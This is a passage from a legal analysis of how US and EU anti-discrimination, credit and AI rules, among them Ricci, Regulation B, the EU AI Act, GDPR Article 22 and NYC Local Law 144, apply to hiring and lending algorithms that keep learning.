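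In the Office's reading, disparate impact should lead to liability only where a practice reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Office presumes that tests and other selection procedures are related to the job, and only irrational or arbitrary practices fail. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact is expected to provide much more, such as data showing that the procedure predicts performance at work. The hiring algorithms that Li and colleagues tested would probably pass under the Office's reading, but they would have had difficulty meeting the Guidelines' standard because they predicted hiring decisions rather than performance at work.

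Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), argues for the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). Burrows says that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that until Congress acts, this test is one of the few ways to hold automated hiring to account.

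Other agencies have followed the Justice Department's lead. The OPM, which manages federal personnel policy, removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 rescinding the agency's part of the Guidelines, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review, but no final rule had been reported by early December. The Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

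This leaves the statute unchanged. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out that the Justice Department opinion is not a court ruling and binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive. The EEOC says it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, records and reporting, so the four-fifths rule never bound courts. An employer can therefore discount the risk of a federal investigation more safely than the risk of a lawsuit.

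Credit law has changed more. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule removing disparate impact from its Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, effective 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes this as the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency responsible for the regulation has said the Act does not cover disparate impact. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB's reading of the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

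### Remedies that use group identity

A lender or employer that voluntarily tries to narrow a gap between groups also faces discrimination law's restrictions on treating people differently because of their group. Many of the technical remedies require information about an applicant's group, and some treat people differently because of it.

The 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Choosing the candidate who ranks highest within their own group, as Grazzi and colleagues propose, looks very much like such an adjustment. So does Schumann and colleagues' correction, which adds the difference between group averages to an individual's estimate. An employer might argue that a model's prediction is not a "test", but this is weak when the prediction decides who gets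 an interview. The employer might also argue that the correction removes a measurement error, which is a stronger argument but requires proving the error.

Separate learners for each group face the same objection when the groups are legally protected, because two people with identical files can get different decisions. An employer could use group data only during training and apply a single rule that ignores group membership. People with identical files would then get the same decision, but the employer would lose the main advantage of separate learners.

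Lenders often don't know applicants' race or sex, because Regulation B generally forbids them to ask about either for loans other than mortgages, with some exceptions. A lender can estimate group membership from names and addresses to measure gaps between groups, but using those estimates in decisions would raise the same legal questions as using applicants' actual race or sex.

In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed an aluminium company to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers until their share of skilled jobs matched their share of the local workforce. The decision still stands, but the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later cases have undercut it. The EEOC's rescission of its 1979 affirmative action guidelines took effect in July 2026, and employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in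 good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

*Special purpose credit programs* allow a lender to reserve credit for an underserved group. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that for-profit lenders may no longer define such a group by certain protected characteristics. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* says the change practically eliminates for-profit programs of this kind.

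### Whether Ricci reaches an adaptive algorithm

In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenants' exam, 58 per cent of white candidates and 32 per cent of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.54. No Black candidate scored high enough for any of the 15 vacancies. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. A group of mostly white firefighters who had done well then sued.

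The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). It held that New Haven engaged in disparate treatment when it discarded the promotion exam results because of the candidates' race. The city could justify this by its fear of a lawsuit only if it had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates was not enough without strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

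The Court added that an employer may consider race when designing a test, before anyone takes it, to give everyone a fair opportunity. A learning algorithm blurs this distinction because it uses this week's results to design next week's rule.

*Ricci* arguably applies because a fairness penalty changes the rule in response to racial results, as New Haven did. An applicant who would have passed under last week's rule may fail under this week's because the algorithm found too few successful applicants from another group. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, took *Ricci* as a reason to build fairness in at the start instead of correcting results afterwards. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, arguing that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, which would cover a group-blind rule chosen to narrow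 a racial gap.

Against this, the legal scholar Pauline Kim argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* leaves employers free to revise an algorithm for future use. New Haven's firefighters had studied for months for a particular exam and already had their results. An applicant who arrives next week has no result to lose and no claim to be judged by last week's version. If applicants had such a claim, an employer that discovered its model was biased would have to keep using it. The Office's broader view also goes beyond what *Ricci* held. It relies partly on a dissent from the Supreme Court's 2024 refusal to hear a challenge to a school's race-neutral admissions policy, which an appeals court had upheld.

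An employer could write down its update procedure before the first applicant arrives and claim that the whole learning process is the design. This helps if every version of the rule treats identical files alike, because nobody then looks at the results and decides to change them. It does not help if the procedure guarantees equal totals across groups whatever happens, because that is a quota even when it is announced in advance.

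Kim's argument seems strongest for periodic updates that apply one group-blind rule to all future applicants. It gives little support to a shield that overrules the model for one person because of their group, and none to an employer that withdraws offers already made. Courts have not yet settled how to treat a weekly fairness penalty. If courts accept the Office's narrow reading of disparate impact, employers will seldom have strong evidence that they would have been liable, so they will also find it harder to use the exception in *Ricci*.

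### The EU's rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs (*feedback loops*). Developers must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. High-risk uses include recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness.

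A lender that learns only from the people it approves has such a loop, and could weaken it by approving some applicants it would otherwise reject. But "as far as possible" does not specify how many of these risky loans to make. The wording also lets a lender argue that its model does not "continue to learn" because staff retrain it offline every quarter, although its data would have much the same bias as if the model updated continuously.

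A high-risk system must go through a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, before release and again after a substantial modification. Under Article 43, a system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. For example, a provider could document a plan to refit the same model every week on the same 20 features and withdraw any version whose group gap exceeds five points. Adding data on applicants' online behaviour would fall outside that plan. The exemption resembles the advice to fix the procedure of an adaptive clinical trial before the results come in. It would cover almost any change if a provider could describe its plan as broadly as "the model will improve with experience".

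None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a private company's system is already in service when the duties begin, they cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A lender could argue that weekly updates change the model's weights but not its design, and so keep an old learning system outside the Act for years.

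### Rights to an explanation of a rule that has since changed

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making the contract exception available even where a human could have made the decision.

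The EU's Court of Justice has read these rights broadly. In *SCHUFA* (2023), it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. It suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result.

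For a learning rule, such an explanation goes out of date quickly. Suppose a lender tells a rejected applicant in March that an income €2,000 higher would have led to approval. By the time the applicant gets a raise, the rule may require €4,000 more. The explanation was still correct for the March decision, but the lender can give it only if it can reconstruct the version of the rule it used that day.

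Human review raises a similar question, because running the file through today's model may give a different answer even though nobody made a mistake in March. The applicant should benefit from the correction if the old version would now count as faulty, but if the lender has only become more cautious, using the new version would penalise the applicant for requesting a review.

Colorado's new law will soon give people rights after an adverse automated decision, including an explanation, information about the data used and an opportunity for meaningful human review, according to Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement*.

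### Whether a yearly snapshot is enough

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as the four-fifths rule does. For tools that produce scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant could cite the figure in a lawsuit.

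Enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

Even full compliance would reveal little about a rule that changes weekly. If an audit covers the previous 12 months and the employer relies on it for another 12, by the end the oldest decisions in it are two years old and the model has been updated 52 times since the last version the auditor saw. The summary must give the date the employer began using the tool, but that date means little when the tool changes every week. An average can also hide a bad period, as it did for the employer whose ratio was 0.65 in the first quarter and 0.85 over the half-year.

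The delay matters for rejected applicants because a Title VII claim normally starts with a complaint to the EEOC within 180 days of the rejection, or 300 days in places with their own enforcement agency, such as New York. If someone is rejected in January and the audit covering that month appears the following January, both deadlines have passed.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required annual impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the state replaced it before the assessments began. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops both requirements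 but keeps duties on disclosure and records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. LawFuel reports that a court order suspending enforcement of the old law also covers the new one. The order lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI doesn't have to file that request until the state finishes writing its detailed rules.

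Federal data collection may shrink as well. Large employers file a yearly report on the sex, race and ethnicity of their workforce, based on a single pay period in the last quarter. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end this and several related reports. Even if they continued, they would be a poor way to audit a hiring algorithm because they count employees but not rejected applicants.

The Uniform Guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations come a little closer to a rule based on change. They call for checks on adverse impact at least once a year, but allow a validated procedure to stay in use until it should reasonably be "reviewed for currency". For a model that learns, a sensible reading would require a review whenever its behaviour has changed noticeably. Anytime-valid tests could trigger these reviews, because an auditor can run them after every decision.

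An auditor would also need to separate changes in the rule from changes in the applicants. In the six-month example, group B's selection rate rose from 24 to 48 per cent, but the auditor cannot tell from the totals whether the model changed or stronger candidates applied. If the employer saves every version of the model, the auditor can run each one on the same 1,000 files, so any difference in selection rates must come from the model. The auditor would need to replace the files from time to time as applicants change. An employer that receives such a report every week also has a weekly record of racial results, which a rejected applicant could use to argue that the next update was a response to race.
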